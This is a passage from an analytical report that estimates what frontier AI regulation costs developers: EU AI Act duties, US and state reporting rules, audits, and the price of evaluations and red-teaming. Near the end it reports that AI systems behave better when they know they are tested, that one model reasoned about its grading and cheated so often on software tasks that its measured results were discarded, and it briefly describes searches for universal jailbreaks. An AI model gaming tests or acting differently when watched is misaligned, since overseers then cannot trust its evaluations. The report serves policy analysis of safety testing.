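The cost is therefore about 1 per cent of the final training run, more than ten times the published ratio. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts such a run at around $100 million, which would make the ratio 1.5 per cent. The gap is just as wide for smaller models. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs tens of millions, while the memo divides by €234 million for a model of that size. If the run costs $18 million, the ratio is nearly 6 per cent.

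The comparison with Anthropic uses the compliance cost of one model but a full year of compute spending. If the company released five such models in a year, each at full cost, compliance would cost $7.6 million, or 0.02 per cent of that spending. The actual cost would have to be about 50 times the memo's estimate for the total to reach 1 per cent.

If internal evaluations took 50 extra people instead of the assumed five, the compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model would rise to €7.2 million, or about 4 per cent of the cost of the final run at the higher rental price. Compliance for five models would then cost $39 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending. An error in the number of evaluators could matter a good deal to a company that trains one model on a tight budget, but compliance would remain a very small share of the largest developers' spending.

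### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate's most surprising omission is the cost of fixing models that fail their evaluations. The Future Society assumed that nine out of ten models at 10^26 FLOP would fail the first time and all would pass the second. It included the cost of the second evaluation but not of the work in between, which might be a new filter, more fine-tuning or, in a bad case, retraining. If the assumed failure rate is right, nearly every frontier developer would have this expense, and it could easily exceed the cost of the evaluation itself.

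The calculation also omits computing time, although running a large model through thousands of test tasks uses the same chips as serving customers. It counts only salaries for internal evaluations, and salaries, expert fees and the flat charge for external ones. These salaries understate what an employee costs, since an advertised salary normally excludes shares, payroll taxes and office space.

The Future Society did not estimate the cost of several duties in Article 28b itself, including data governance, cybersecurity, logging of energy use, safeguards against illegal output and a public summary of copyrighted training data. It left them out because many of the requirements matched existing practice or, in the case of efficient hardware, saved money. That is reasonable for fine-tuning against harmful speech, which developers did before any law required it. It is a much bigger assumption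 for security, because a company may have some protection for its model weights and still fall far short of the standard a regulator wants.

The memo doesn't estimate the cost of delay, although it assumes that a repeat evaluation at 10^26 FLOP takes three months. A developer that can't release the model during that time loses revenue. That lost revenue isn't compliance spending, but it may matter more to the company than the evaluator's fee.

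The final Act dropped the requirement that general-purpose models have a quality management system, which accounts for almost a quarter of the memo's estimated cost at 10^26 FLOP. But for models with systemic risk, it added a duty to track and report serious incidents and explicitly extended cybersecurity to the physical infrastructure, according to *AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Houthoff. The claim that Article 28b was an upper bound therefore didn't hold for every duty.

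The Code of Practice is more detailed still. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) goes through the Code's commitments one by one. Campos founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on AI risk management. Developers that follow the Code have to write scenarios of how a model could cause harm, estimate how likely the harm is, and monitor the model after release. They need an executive responsible for each risk, a committee to oversee the risks and an internal audit function. They also have to protect model weights against all attackers less capable than a state, including their own employees. Campos called the security requirement "a very big endeavor" and doubted that companies would meet it by mid-2026.

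The 2023 calculation includes none of this, and some of it recurs every year however many models a company releases. Ten full-time people in risk management and internal audit, at the memo's lower salary of €200,000, would cost €2 million a year, more than the entire estimate for a 10^26 FLOP model.

One clause in the Code can lower the total cost of compliance. Campos gave the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If it can show that the large one is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. Multiplying the full cost per model by the number of releases would then greatly overstate the total.

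### Later estimates

No later itemised estimate for general-purpose models appears to exist, either for the final duties or for the Code. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, the Code contains no cost figure, only the remark that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

Official figures cover other parts of the Act. When the Commission proposed to simplify it in November 2025, its staff calculated savings from changes to the rules on high-risk systems and staff training. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the original estimate that the duties for high-risk systems would cost their providers at most €100 million to €500 million a year in total, plus about €100 million for verification. It does not estimate costs for providers of general-purpose models. Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, listed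 no cost to business in its draft implementing law, on the grounds that companies' duties come directly from the EU regulation.

The figures for high-risk systems also appear in arguments about the Act as a whole. Helzer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the heaviest burdens fall on developers of general-purpose AI. However, the amounts in the article are for small firms that build high-risk systems, at €300,000 to €400,000 at the start and €29,277 a year per system.

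The amounts are still a useful check on The Future Society's estimate. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 to bring into compliance and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. A company that sells software for screening job applicants would thus initially pay about two-fifths of the memo's estimate for a 10^26 FLOP model. Both figures could be right, since the rules for high-risk systems are more prescriptive, but the comparison suggests that the memo's figure is not generous.

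The largest industry estimate covers all EU digital rules, not just those for AI. *Costs to U.S. Companies from EU Digital Regulation*, from the technology trade association CCIA, puts compliance at $430 million a year for a typical covered company. CCIA's press release, *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), gives a total of $2.2 billion, which implies about five companies. Neither page gives a separate figure for the rules on general-purpose models. Even if those rules accounted for the whole $430 million, the cost would be about 1 per cent of compute spending at Anthropic's current rate.

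Supporters of regulation have been no more specific. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the cost of compliance as a small fraction of development cost, on the grounds that an organisation that can afford so much compute can also afford the cost of scrutiny. This is plausible for the companies with the largest budgets, but the paper doesn't estimate the cost of any specific obligation.

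A better estimate would need to establish what developers already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* offers a starting point. It pairs each safety and security measure in a draft of the Code with passages from the published safety frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies. However, published policies don't show how many people carry them out, and the researchers did not assess whether any company complied. Campos also observed that each company had picked a different set of practices and none was ahead on everything, so the added cost of the same Code would differ between companies.

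## Paperwork, incident reports and audits: official and simulated hour counts

The frameworks, reports and notices that the laws require mostly cost staff time, which governments have long estimated for other kinds of paperwork. The usual method is a multiplication:

yearly cost = hours per response × responses per firm × hourly wage × number of firms

For example, if a form is due four times a year and each filing takes 50 hours of work by staff paid $60 an hour, it costs each firm $12,000 a year, or $120,000 across ten firms.

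The US Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate the burden of the information they collect and to consult the public about it. The burden includes the time and money needed to produce, keep and send the information, but the implementing rules exclude work that a company would do in the normal course of business. A rule that requires the results of tests developers already run can therefore have a low hour count even if the tests cost millions.

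### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in the Federal Register that companies file quarterly reports on large AI models. The rule would apply to any US company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months, and to owners of very large computing clusters. Companies would notify BIS by email, and BIS would reply with questions about their training plans, the protection of their model weights and the results of any red-teaming. They would have 30 days to answer, 14 to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear.

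BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. For 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about two working weeks for one person every quarter. If the total was right but only five companies had qualified, the average would have been 1,000 hours. BIS didn't explain in the proposal how it arrived at the total, but it had some experience from a mandatory survey on the same subjects that it sent to developers in January 2024. Companies that had answered the survey in full would only have had to report changes.

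The trade associations CCIA and TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce all said the estimate was too low. CCIA wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, particularly with quarterly deadlines (CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024)). It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, but offered no hour count of its own.

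Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, told a trade publication that companies could pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. If one company paid that for 333 hours of work, the wage would be at least $1,700 an hour. The range makes more sense as the price of all 5,000 hours, at $114 to $163 an hour, or about $38,000 to $54,000 for each of 15 companies.

The law firm Hinckley Allen counted 50 comments on the proposal and expected a final rule within months (*Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*). But AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists the rule as a proposal, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the executive order behind it as repealed. No company has therefore had to file these reports every quarter, so there are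 no actual hours to show who was right about the estimate.

### How reliable official hour counts are

*Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 paperwork estimates from four agencies, not including the Commerce Department. The agencies generally relied on existing data, such as figures from earlier years, and used professional judgment where they had none. There is very little earlier data for reports on frontier models, so estimates for them have to be based mostly on judgment.

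In 76 of the 200 cases, the agency never converted the hours into dollars, although the White House budget office requires this. The budget office approved all 76 anyway. BIS's proposal doesn't convert its hours into dollars either. When agencies did calculate a cost, some included benefits such as insurance contributions and others counted only wages. The budget office has since published guidance directing agencies to include benefits.

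GAO also found large mistakes that neither the agencies nor the budget office had noticed. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors go in both directions, they don't justify raising every official estimate by a standard factor.

Agencies could improve their estimates by asking the companies that fill in the forms, but they rarely do. In 113 of the 200 cases, the agency reported consulting the public beyond its official notice, and only six of those consultations concerned the number of hours. GAO suggested that Congress require agencies to consult more widely, but as of February 2026 Congress had not done so.

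### Language models as compliance officers

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favour light regulation, used chatbots to estimate compliance hours. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and asked how many hours they would need in the first year and in each later year. For the BIS rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with the official 333.

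Rinehart ran the same test on two regulations under California's consumer privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. The state's economists, who had talked to people in the industry, estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's from 90 to 250. For the other regulation, which lets consumers opt out of automated decisions, the official estimate was 240 to 360 hours. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 450 to 730 hours, and ChatGPT's from 80 to 300.

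Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted higher costs than official sources and that governments may systematically underestimate the burden. The first-year figures only partly support this, because ChatGPT's estimate for the BIS rule was below the official one and Grok's was just 14 per cent above it. The pattern is clearer for later years. For the risk assessments, California expected 18 to 36 hours a year after the first year, while the three models estimated 40 to 240.

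In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published in June, Rinehart (2025) applied a similar method to the RAISE Act, which was then in committee. Rinehart used the models to estimate from the bill's text that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At 2,080 working hours a year, the first-year range equals about 0.5 to 1.35 full-time employees.

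These numbers are useful for checking whether an official figure is wildly wrong, which is roughly how Rinehart presents them. The article calls all of the estimates "heroic" and describes the models' answers as a "gut check". They are not evidence of what any company has spent. The models had no timesheets, and when two of them agree, it may be because they learned from the same published estimates. Much of the wide range for the RAISE Act may come from the method, since the models' answers also differed by a factor of four for the BIS rule, which covered only reporting. Rinehart took the range as a sign that the law's costs would be unpredictable.

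The simulated estimates also can't include much testing, even though the bill required it. In The Future Society's cost estimate, five internal evaluators would work a total of about 2,600 hours over three months on a single model of 10^24 FLOP, nearly as many hours as the highest simulated estimate for the entire act.

The final law is narrower than the bill the models were given. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required a "safety and security protocol" that partly overlapped with California's framework (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). A developer would have had to write two similar documents or one that satisfied both states. On 27 March 2026,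 Hochul signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the audit and the separate protocol but added the disclosure statement. For a company that already complies with SB 53, the remaining New York paperwork should take far less than 1,070 hours.

### From hours to dollars

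The hourly rate affects the cost more than the number of hours does. California's economists used $56.40, the average wage of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). Rinehart objected that many businesses would hire outside specialists, and found market rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for front-end engineers. Frontier developers also pay their staff unusually well. The Anthropic researcher's salary in The Future Society's memo comes to about $220 an hour.

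| Hourly rate | BIS rule, 333 hours | RAISE bill, first year, 1,070–2,810 hours | RAISE bill, later years, 280–1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56.40 (California's average) | $19,000 | $60,000–$158,000 | $16,000–$90,000 |
| $100.61 (lawyer) | $34,000 | $108,000–$283,000 | $28,000–$161,000 |
| $220 (AI researcher) | $73,000 | $235,000–$618,000 | $62,000–$352,000 |
| $395 (outside engineer) | $132,000 | $423,000–$1.11 million | $111,000–$632,000 |

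The highest figure, $1.11 million, is 0.6 per cent of the $180 million cost of one 10^26 FLOP run and 0.003 per cent of Anthropic's yearly compute spending at its late-2026 rate. If the actual hours were ten times the models' estimates, the share of compute spending would still be 0.03 per cent.

### The cost of each duty

Official estimates for similar work can help price each duty in the state laws, but some of the hours have to be guesses. The following budget is for a large developer that releases five models a year and pays everyone $220 an hour, which is high for office staff.

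The developer has to write a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Six people working on this for a month would spend about 1,000 hours, at a cost of $220,000. California's economists assumed that later privacy risk assessments would cost 15 to 30 per cent as much as the first year's. At the same rate, reviewing the framework would cost $33,000 to $66,000 a year. These figures don't include the testing and security that the developer promises in the framework.

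The closest official comparison for transparency reports is the privacy risk assessment, in which a business must also explain what it does, weigh the risks and send a short version to the state. The official estimate was 120 hours per assessment, and the highest estimate from a language model was 580. At those rates, reports for five frontier models would take 600 to 2,900 hours and cost $132,000 to $638,000. A frontier model is harder to describe than a customer database, but a developer can reuse text from one report to the next. An early version of SB 53 explicitly allowed this where the reasoning had not materially changed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

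**Summaries on internal use.** Large developers must send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The BIS estimate of 333 hours a year is a reasonable guide, since it covers quarterly reports by the same companies on similar subjects. It may be somewhat high, because BIS also wanted information about computing clusters and the ownership of model weights. At 333 hours, the summaries cost about $73,000 a year. California's Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet called the quarterly schedule unnecessary, but their main worry was that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries.

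**Incident reports.** Under the committee's version of SB 53, a report would be short, containing the date, the reasons the event qualified as a critical safety incident and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The expense comes from investigating the event before the reporting deadline. The same three trade associations complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53's final amendments also limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, which should reduce the number of reports. One full-time employee to prepare for incidents and handle the reports would cost $458,000 a year. Most of that pays for readiness, so the cost would be nearly the same in a year without incidents.

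**Whistleblower channel.** The company needs an anonymous reporting channel, quarterly briefings for directors and a notice of employees' rights. A half-time investigator would cost $229,000 a year. The trade associations argued that California law already protected most of these employees. If so, many companies will have a reporting channel they can adapt, and the added cost will be lower.

| Duty | Hours in the first year | Cost at $220 an hour |
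|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1,000 | $220,000 |
| Five transparency reports | 600–2,900 | $132,000–$638,000 |
| Quarterly summaries | 333 | $73,000 |
| Incident reports | 2,080 | $458,000 |
| Whistleblower channel | 1,040 | $229,000 |
| Total | 5,053–7,353 | $1.1–$1.6 million |

In later years, the total would fall to between $0.9 million and $1.5 million because the framework review would be cheaper. The first-year total is two to three times the language models' highest hour count for the RAISE bill, mainly because it includes a full-time employee for incidents. Only the cost of the transparency reports rises with the number of models.

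This is a gross cost, and the incremental cost is probably much lower for the largest companies. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and pointed to its published safety policy and system cards. *SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), the analysis prepared for the Assembly's final vote, reprints the letter. A company that supports a bill has a reason to make it sound easy to follow, but anyone can check that these documents existed before the law did. The quarterly summaries are more likely to be a new expense, because developers had no reason to send them to California before the law required it.

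### What an audit might cost

California's SB 53 originally had no audit requirement, and the final law has none either. In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee added a yearly third-party audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee set the start at 2030 to give what it called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The amendments of 5 September removed the audit. Since New York dropped its version too, only the Illinois requirement remains, and it starts two years before California's would have.

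Nobody has yet paid for an Illinois audit, so its cost has to be estimated by comparison. California's privacy regulations require some businesses to have cybersecurity audits. Rinehart quotes the official estimate that these would cost a total of $2.0 billion in the first year and $308 million to $615 million in each later year. The average first-year cost would be about $38,000 if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law needed an audit, or about $153,000 if only a quarter did. Most of these businesses are far smaller and simpler than a frontier developer, so an Illinois audit will probably cost a good deal more.

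A calculation from staff time gives a higher range. If a small audit takes five people three months, at the cybersecurity consultants' rate of $148 an hour, the fee would be about $385,000. A large audit that takes ten people six months, at $395 an hour, would cost $4.1 million in fees. The developer's own staff also have to find documents, answer questions and supervise auditors who read sensitive material on the premises. If they spend as many hours as the auditors, at $220 an hour, the total rises to about $960,000 for the small audit and $6.4 million for the large one.

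The audit could therefore cost several times as much as all the other paperwork combined, but $6.4 million is 0.016 per cent of Anthropic's yearly compute spending.

The first audits could cost more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works and there may be few qualified firms to choose from. The California committee thought the industry would need until 2030 to meet demand from large developers, and Illinois's rules on financial independence will exclude some of the firms that know these companies best. But the audit requires no new tests of the model, so if the developer keeps good records, much of the work should be comparing them with the published framework.

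### Costs to the state

Bennett's analysis of SB 53 gives official estimates of what the law would cost California's own agencies, but it does not estimate what developers would spend. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and summaries, might need a budget in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a one-off sum for its reporting system. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to review the law's definitions. If the Department of Justice hired staff to enforce the law, it would spend at least the low hundreds of thousands.

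It also includes $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that SB 53 set up alongside the safety rules. CalCompute is unrelated to developers' duties, so this money isn't part of the cost of regulating them.

California pays for most of this from its general budget, so the amounts don't belong in a developer's compliance cost. In New York and Illinois, some of the money should be counted because large developers pay fees. New York's costs are still unclear. In February 2026, the state's acting financial regulator described the new oversight office as a stand-alone body supported by the Department of Financial Services (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The office has wider responsibilities for digital safety, so developers should owe only part of its budget. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler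 (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

California's three agencies might need about $4 million a year in total. If New York eventually spent that much on administering the act, and five companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $800,000 a year. That is nearly as much as the low estimate for all of a developer's own paperwork.

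## What evaluations and red-teaming cost: staff, compute, experts and time

The paperwork budget excludes the tests themselves, which require computing time, specialist staff and outside experts. No developer publishes what its tests cost, but several describe them in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the tests for three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which the company launched in July 2026. Most of that work has a market price or closely resembles work whose cost is known.

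### Automated tests

OpenAI ran 18 of its own tests for dangerous capabilities: seven in biology, six in cybersecurity and five on whether the models could speed up AI research. Some are sets of questions with fixed answers, such as 350 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. In others, the model uses tools and works through many steps. In one of these, ExploitGym, the model has up to six hours to turn each of 869 known software flaws into a working attack.

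Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected prices for public agent tests:

| Test | One run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | A set of general assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming problems | $4–$1,600 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

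The wide ranges come from the choice of model and of scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40 per cent of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42 per cent.

Individual evaluation runs are cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 agent runs, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run and about $4,400 per model. Safety tests can cost just as little. In *ORBIT* (2026), which tests the safety of systems made up of several agents, 50 attempts at a coding task cost an average of $41, and all its experiments cost less than $8,000 in total.

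But a single run gives little evidence of how reliably a model behaves. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would raise the leaderboard's cost to $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. Most of these figures are prices that customers pay, while a developer that tests its own model pays only for the computing.

If each of OpenAI's 18 tests cost $500 per model, testing all three models once would cost $27,000. If each test cost $10,000 per model and was run eight times, the total would be $4.3 million.

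### Human baselines and new questions

Developers often interpret a model's score by comparing it with human experts' scores. OpenAI's biology tests use baselines from 36 virologists, 19 scientists with laboratory experience and 12 other PhD experts. The group of 12 provided the baseline for a 156-question test. If each of them spent 15 minutes on every question, they worked 468 hours in total.

A reasonable price for that time is $150 an hour. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, used this rate for skilled programming work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. At that rate, the 12 experts would cost about $70,000. METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost up to $85,000.

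Creating a benchmark can cost much more than running it. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Developers can use a benchmark for many models, but it may not stay useful for long. Models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, often within months of publication, and a benchmark that every new model passes can no longer help to rule out a risk.

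### Red-teaming

OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different prohibited requests. The A100 has slightly less than a third of the H100's peak speed, so the search took the equivalent of about 221,000 H100-hours. That would cost $442,000 at $2 an hour or $574,000 at $2.60. At $1.50 per A100-hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for a weaker chip, it would cost $1.05 million.

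Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI does not say how many people they used. Microsoft's red team alone used more than 70 experts over several weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If each of the four organisations had three people working for five weeks, at the $148 an hour that cybersecurity consultants charge, the work would cost $355,000. With ten people each, at $395 an hour, it would cost $3.2 million.

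Red-teaming has no obvious stopping point, so its cost depends on how much remaining risk the developer accepts. The best attack from OpenAI's automated search initially succeeded on 10 per cent of tasks, and further safeguards cut that to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about and planned to keep running automated attacks after the launch.

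### Trials with novices

The most expensive single test with a known price is a controlled trial of whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use language models and the internet, and half to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

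The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year. The money paid for a biosafety laboratory, wages, materials and sample analysis. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the cost was about $84 per hour of participation, or $12,400 per person.

Even this trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers calculated that, because so few participants finished the core tasks, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A more precise answer would require more participants or a longer trial. By contrast, testing a second model with participants already in the laboratory adds little to the cost, most of which is fixed.

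Developers can't run such a trial for every release. Four new frontier models came out during this one. METR's post proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the cheaper tests are still informative. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI similarly relied partly on earlier laboratory studies and noted that new ones might change its conclusions.

Companies can also share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. If five developers split that equally and each released five models a year, each would pay $152,000 per release.

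Studies done on a computer need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people without a scientific background over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience who typically did one task each. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that computer-based studies can't measure manual skill, which beginners often lack, and that laboratory studies can take months to plan and run.

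### Outside testers and their budgets

Five outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.6 in addition to the four red-teaming firms. UK AISI tested the model's cyber capabilities, its safeguards and whether it would sabotage safety research. METR examined how well it could work alone, and Apollo Research looked for deception. SecureBio tested its biological knowledge, and Irregular tested its hacking skills.

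UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Dividing the whole budget among 100 people gives £55,000 per person per month, or about $71,500 at $1.30 to the pound. At that rate, ten people working for a month would cost $715,000, far more than the €216,000 The Future Society assumed for an external evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model. The rate is somewhat too high, because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and also does research unrelated to any one release.

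METR is much smaller. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists expenses of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million, which GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* dates to the 2024 financial year. If METR had spent everything on ten model evaluations, each would have cost $820,000. METR has since become more ambitious, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Computing is a modest expense for at least one similar organisation, Epoch AI, whose *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant for compute in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support three months later.

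Developers pay very little of the cost of outside evaluations. British taxpayers fund UK AISI. METR depends on donations, and developers give it free access to their models, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes. Developers still have to prepare that access and answer questions. If a law required them to pay for outside evaluations, their costs could rise by millions of dollars per release even if the amount of testing stayed the same.

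### A worked example for one release

The following budget is for a release like GPT-5.6, with three models tested together. The low estimate assumes that the developer reuses most of its tests, shares the laboratory trials and gets outside evaluations free. The high estimate assumes that it creates a large new benchmark, runs its own trial and pays five outside testing organizations to provide ten people each for a month.

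OpenAI doesn't disclose how many of its own staff worked on the tests, so that row is a guess of either ten people for three months or 50 people for four months. Each person costs $220 an hour, or about $38,000 a month, the same rate as in the paperwork budget. The person-months for the new benchmark are calculated as if all the money went to experts paid $150 an hour.

| Item | Low cost | Low person-months | High cost | High person-months |
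|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | $1.1 million | 30 | $7.6 million | 200 |
| Automated capability tests | $27,000 | – | $4.3 million | – |
| Baselines and new questions | $70,000 | 3 | $2.9 million | 112 |
| Automated red-teaming | $442,000 | – | $1.05 million | – |
| Human red-teaming | $355,000 | 14 | $3.2 million | 46 |
| Laboratory trial | $152,000 | 4 | $1.9 million | 48 |
| Outside testers' fees | $0 | – | $3.6 million | 50 |
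| Total | $2.2 million | about 50 | $24.5 million | about 456 |

The low total is about twice what The Future Society assumed for all evaluations of a 10^26 FLOP model, and the high total is more than 20 times as much. Testing would cost 1.2 to 14 per cent of the $180 million cost of a single 10^26 FLOP training run. A developer with five such releases a year would spend $11 million to $123 million on testing. That is 0.03 to 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's current compute spending, or 0.3 to 3 per cent of what it spent on research and training compute in 2025.

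Internal testing staff is the largest item in both estimates and has the weakest evidence. If 200 people worked on internal testing for four months, that alone would cost $30.5 million. A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a headcount.

The budget excludes the safeguards themselves and the engineering work to repair them. It also excludes OpenAI's tests of medical accuracy, factual errors and gender stereotypes, which have little to do with catastrophic risk and a company has commercial reasons to run.

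### What raises the price

More capable models have to be tested on longer tasks, which raises the cost of paying people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set by early 2026. At $150 an hour, one human attempt costs $1,200 for an eight-hour task and $6,000 for a week-long (40-hour) task. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $360,000 for eight-hour tasks and $1.8 million for week-long ones.

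Evaluations also need larger budgets for running the models. In joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, METR researchers argue that many tests understate what models can do because they stop the models too early. On one benchmark, agents spend at most a few dollars on problems that would take hundreds of dollars' worth of human labour. This matters for safety because a criminal may be willing to spend more than the evaluator did. Allowing $100 for each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges would cost about $87,000 per model. In the programming experiment described by The Decoder, METR let agents spend up to $10,000 on a single task.

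A harder problem is that, according to METR, AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better as a result. METR may therefore need highly realistic simulations, and it isn't sure these are feasible. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored more often than GPT-5.5 did on a set of evaluations. It says such results can deserve the same caution as answers to questions the model saw in training. In the worst case, the evaluator pays for a test and has to discard the result. METR came close to this with Sol, which cheated so often on software tasks that METR did not consider the measured time horizon reliable.

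### What lowers it

Automation replaces some of the most expensive hours of work. To test a new model, OpenAI now has it write the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and uses another model to look for violations. These tests need no actors or invented scenarios, and the new model almost never reasoned about being graded. The method works less well for dangerous biology or cyberattacks, because ordinary conversations contain few realistic examples.

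Developers can reuse much of the rest. Many of OpenAI's red-teamers have worked on several launches and already know its safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then added new automated attacks. Reuse spreads the fixed cost of finding an attack over every later model tested against it.

Evaluators can use fewer questions to cut the computing needed for tests with fixed answers by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, according to Hugging Face. For agent tests, the best reduction is a factor of two to 3.5. Even these savings may not be available to safety evaluators, because they often need to find rare failures, which is harder than ranking models.

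### Shorter testing periods

Outside testers often get very little time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that developers sometimes test models before release under significant time constraints. miclchen compiled the published testing periods with an AI model's help and checked some of them by hand. The last row comes from OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6.

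| Model and launch | Outside tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | about 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
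| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four red-teaming firms | more than a month |

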